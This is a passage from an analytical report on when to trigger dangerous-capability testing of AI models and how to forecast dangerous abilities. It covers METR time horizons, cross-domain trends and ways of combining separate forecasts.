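At an index value of 1, for testing to be worthwhile, a miss has to cost about 170 times as much as a test if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 30 times as much if it is 0.7. Suppose a full test costs $500,000, and an undetected dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected cost of a miss is then $100 million, or 200 times the cost of the test, so testing is worthwhile at either correlation. This assumes that the test would detect the danger and that the developer would then prevent the harm. If testing would prevent only half of the harm, the expected benefit falls to 100 times the cost of the test, which is enough at 0.7 but not at 0.9.

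Needless tests also take up the time of the few people who can run them. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. According to its policy's change log, this made teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods, so the company extended the interval to six months. A regulator who sets the trigger too low could similarly get many quick assessments that miss what a slower one would find.

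Missing a catastrophic system will usually do far more harm than running a needless test, which favours a low trigger. But the trigger should lead to a test, not directly to expensive safeguards. If every model above an index value of 1 required the strictest security, about six in seven would have it unnecessarily, even at a correlation of 0.9, and developers would have good reason to oppose a low trigger.

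### Abilities that nobody has listed

Separate limits work only for abilities that someone has thought to list. The three developers' lists differ on cyberattacks and manipulation, so an assessor who relies on one company's list may leave out a danger that another company takes seriously. Combining the lists takes little effort and removes these gaps. It doesn't help with an ability that none of them includes, because no one will have written a test for it.

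A general trigger offers some protection here, because when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, testers can look for new abilities without knowing in advance what they will find. Google continues to look for further risk domains, and OpenAI has research categories for risks it doesn't yet know how to measure. Open-ended testing can find abilities that need their own limits, though it can't show that no dangerous ones remain.

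The general trigger doesn't cover most narrow biological tools, because California's law applies only to models that a developer trained on broad data and designed for general use. The law's incident reports could reveal some dangers that tests missed, but mostly after harm has happened. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. For models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law encourages a report but doesn't require one, so the state may not hear about a danger that first appears in a smaller model.

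## Forecasting from one trend or several

Safeguards take time to build, so developers and governments want to know when models will reach a dangerous level as well as what that level is. The simplest forecast uses one trend. The forecaster picks a measure of capability, fits its trend, decides at what level a danger begins and reads off the date when the trend gets there. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

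wait = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / current level)

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon this way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and extends it to the number of hours a skilled person works in a day (8), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher plans around a doubling every four months and says "you can put it on a calendar".

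METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Suppose a danger begins at a horizon of 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. Models would reach it in May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in May 2028 if it doubles every seven.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

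METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The test has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them all. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

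p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by 1.8. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

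The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can work. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's testers started with little background, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours.

A horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model with a two-hour horizon will fail half its attempts at a particular two-hour hacking task, because it may succeed every time.

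### Limits above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until late 2026. Estimating a model's horizon requires some tasks that the model usually fails, and few of those were left for the best models. Lee reports that the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the faster pace, so uncertainty about the starting point alone can move a forecast by more than a year. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

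In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how quickly such a forecast can go wrong. In January, the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecast based on tasks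 that a computer can score may therefore give too early a date for a harm pathway that depends on judgement.

Forecasts of very long horizons also assume that every doubling of task length is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the available tasks take people up to 30 hours, and offers only a hypothetical curve for how difficulty rises beyond a day. If a model that can manage a week's work has already learned to plan and correct its mistakes, going from a week to a month may be easier than going from an hour to four hours. It could also be harder, because small errors have more time to accumulate.

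Changing the test can change the forecast too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In early 2026, one of its forecasters moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to METR's newer set of tasks.

### Takeoff models with one variable

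A *takeoff model* forecasts how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The main variable in Tom Davidson's 2023 model is effective compute. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including AI research, which makes effective compute rise faster. The model includes many tasks, but AI learns to do them in a fixed order along one scale.

Treating capability as a single variable makes the feedback manageable. A model with separate variables for hacking, biology and persuasion would need an equation for how each responds to money, chips and research, and few abilities have long enough records to fit one. A single variable is also enough to study some causes of faster or slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives from a simple model that if the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth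 rate of the time horizon halves too, so a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. The result assumes that AI research doesn't start to speed itself up without more computing power.

Forecasting models that treat AI capability as one dimension can help estimate the overall pace of progress. They are a poor guide to whether AI systems will become dangerous at hacking before they become dangerous at biology, because the modeller has to choose that order in advance.

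### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) checks whether the software trend holds in other domains. METR estimated how long the tasks in existing benchmarks take people and worked out time horizons from published scores.

| Domain | Frontier 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
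| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | From driving data, with a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Video has no meaningful time horizon because longer videos are not much harder for the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Epoch AI similarly notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

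The levels in METR's study are rough. For many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and assumed that β was 0.6. Some of the human times are also guesses, and one of the researchers timed himself on the questions from the MATH benchmark. The differences between domains are probably too large for these errors to explain, but the difference between a doubling time of three months in one domain and five in another may not be real.

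None of the domains is a dangerous capability, though METR listed benchmarks for exploiting software vulnerabilities and for laboratory protocols as future work. METR suspects that researchers tend to publish benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen, which would make progress in the typical domain look faster than it is.

Growth also depends on test conditions. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the task category, which is about two to three times as long as METR's recent figure for agents. The differences between categories are noisy because several contain few benchmarks.

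### Comparing the trends of 2026

By November 2026, several organisations had published figures on the pace of progress, and they seemed to conflict.

| Measure | What it covers | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Many benchmarks combined | About 15 points a year |
| METR's 80% horizon | Software tasks | Doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024 |
| AISI's 80% horizon | Short, self-contained hacking tasks | Doubling every 4.7 months, then faster |
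| OpenAI's internal figures | Real research work | Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months |

Scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI had found since April 2024. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was about five points above that trend, but one model isn't enough to establish a new one.

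Index points must be converted before they can be compared with doubling times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year is three doublings a year, or one every four months, which matches METR's trend. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

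The figures from METR and AISI are easier to compare, since both measure task length by the time a human expert would take and use an 80% success rate. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do but keeps the results comparable over time.

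Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. From there, a forecaster would have expected an eight-hour horizon in December 2028 at the slower pace and August 2027 at the faster one. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to determine its horizon, but both forecasts were probably more than a year too late.

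AISI compares models' scores on written questions with experts' scores, which were 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from these scores without knowing how long each question takes a person.

The general trend may also differ for models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which covered unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos but no other change of pace. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR attributes most of it to AI helping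 with the research.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's figures are the hardest to compare with the others. In September 2026 the company published its January to July success rates on its own research tasks, and Naam interpreted them as showing a roughly flat horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes and says it grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

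The two accounts are compatible. If the four published percentages lie on METR's kind of curve, with the task lengths set at three and six hours, the horizons are roughly as follows:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 141 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The calculation is rough, because it extends a line through two points to much shorter tasks. But it shows that people can reasonably describe progress in the same data as fast or nearly flat, depending on the success rate they care about.

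This is because the curve became flatter, so whether an agent succeeds now depends less on the task's length, though it depends a good deal on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short, the 80% horizon will stay low until they improve at that work.

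OpenAI's tasks may also have become harder over the year, because researchers can hand over more difficult work as agents improve. METR's tasks don't change in this way between updates, so its trend is a cleaner measure of improvement in the models. OpenAI's figures better reflect what the models achieve in messy conditions, which a real attack would probably also involve.

### When two abilities grow at different rates

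Suppose two AI abilities both have a time horizon of one hour today, and both become dangerous at 40 hours. The first ability's horizon doubles every four months and the second's every eight. A forecaster who assumes one shared trend, with a growth rate halfway between the two, will predict too late a date for the first ability and too early a date for the second.

| | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | Reaches 40 hours |
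|---|---|---|---|
| First ability | 4 months | 64 hours | Month 21 |
| Second ability | 8 months | 8 hours | Month 43 |
| Shared trend | 5.3 months | 23 hours | Month 28 |

The forecast from the shared trend is seven months too late for the first ability and 14 months too early for the second. The danger begins in month 21 if either ability is enough for a catastrophe and in month 43 if both are needed, but the shared trend gives month 28 in both cases.

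Forecasting from one trend is much less of a problem when abilities differ in level than when they differ in growth rate. In METR's study, computer-use horizons were about 50 times shorter than programming horizons but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each, so a forecaster could predict computer-use horizons by adding two years to the programming trend. No fixed delay works for the two abilities in the table, because the gap between them grows from a factor of 8 after two years to 64 after four.

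### Separate forecasts with shared causes

An assessor should therefore forecast each dangerous ability separately, from tests of that ability and at the success rate its pathway requires. The difficulty is that many abilities have only two or three comparable results. In that case, the general trend can serve as a *prior*, an initial estimate that the assessor adjusts as specific evidence comes in. If both estimates have roughly normal errors, the combined growth rate is

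g = (g₀/s₀² + g₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

where g₀ is the general growth rate, g₁ is the rate measured for the ability, and s₀ and s₁ are their uncertainties. The value of s₀ should reflect how much growth varies between abilities, not just how precisely the forecaster knows the general trend.

Suppose the general trend is three doublings a year, give or take one, and a few biology results suggest 1.5, also give or take one. The combined estimate is 2.25, or a doubling every 5.3 months. If more results cut the uncertainty of the biology figure to 0.5, the estimate falls to 1.8, because the biology figure now has four times the weight of the general trend.

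Growth rates in METR's domains ranged from 0.6 doublings a year for self-driving to about four for mathematics contests, so an uncertainty of one doubling a year may be too small. The prior could also be too high for some abilities. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, so laboratory work and persuasion may not have sped up as much. A prior about growth doesn't provide a starting level, so the assessor has to test the ability at least once.

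An assessor who forecasts abilities separately shouldn't treat the risks as independent. A shortage of chips would slow progress on most abilities, and a better training method could speed up many of them. In the two-ability example, if slower growth in computing power halved both growth rates from the start, the first ability would reach 40 hours in month 43 and the second in month 85.

Suppose two abilities each have a 30% chance of becoming dangerous within a year. If they are independent, there is a 9% chance that both do and a 51% chance that at least one does. Now suppose the year is equally likely to be fast or slow for AI progress as a whole, and each ability has a 55% chance in a fast year and a 5% chance in a slow one. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of both rises to 15% and the chance of at least one falls to 45%.

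With more than two abilities, a simulation is easier than a formula. In each run, the assessor draws one value for the overall pace of progress, applies it to every ability, adds separate variation to each, and records when each pathway opens. The assessor repeats the run thousands of times. Before relying on the simulated dates, the assessor can fit the model to older systems only and compare its predictions with later results, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does for METR's trend.
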